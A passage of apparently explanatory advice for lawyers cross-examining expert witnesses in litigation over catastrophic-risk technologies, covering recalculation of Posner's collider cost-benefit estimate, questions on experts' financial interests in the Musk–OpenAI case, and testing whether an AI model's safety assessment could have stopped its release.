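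The lawyer should then change the inputs. The American judge Richard Posner estimated that the earlier collider would leave society $100 million worse off, after allowing for a tiny risk of extinction. Johnson replaced two of Posner's rough guesses with similar ones, and the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson also seems to have left out a step in which Posner doubled the loss to allow for future generations. With that step, the gain would be about $950 million. The conclusion would still hold, but an opposing lawyer could exploit the error, so each side should have someone recalculate its own expert's figures before the trial.

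Questions about a witness's financial interests are fair but seldom decisive, so a few short ones are enough. Russell's fee gave him a reason to please Musk's lawyers, but a developer's safety researcher may own shares worth far more than that fee. Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI ask about Musk's interest in his rival AI company, but she refused to let the questioning turn into a separate trial about that company.

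A lawyer questioning a witness who says a model is safe should ask which test result would have stopped its release. If the witness can't name one, the judge has reason to doubt that the safety assessment could have changed the decision to release the model, and doesn't need to understand how the model works to see this.
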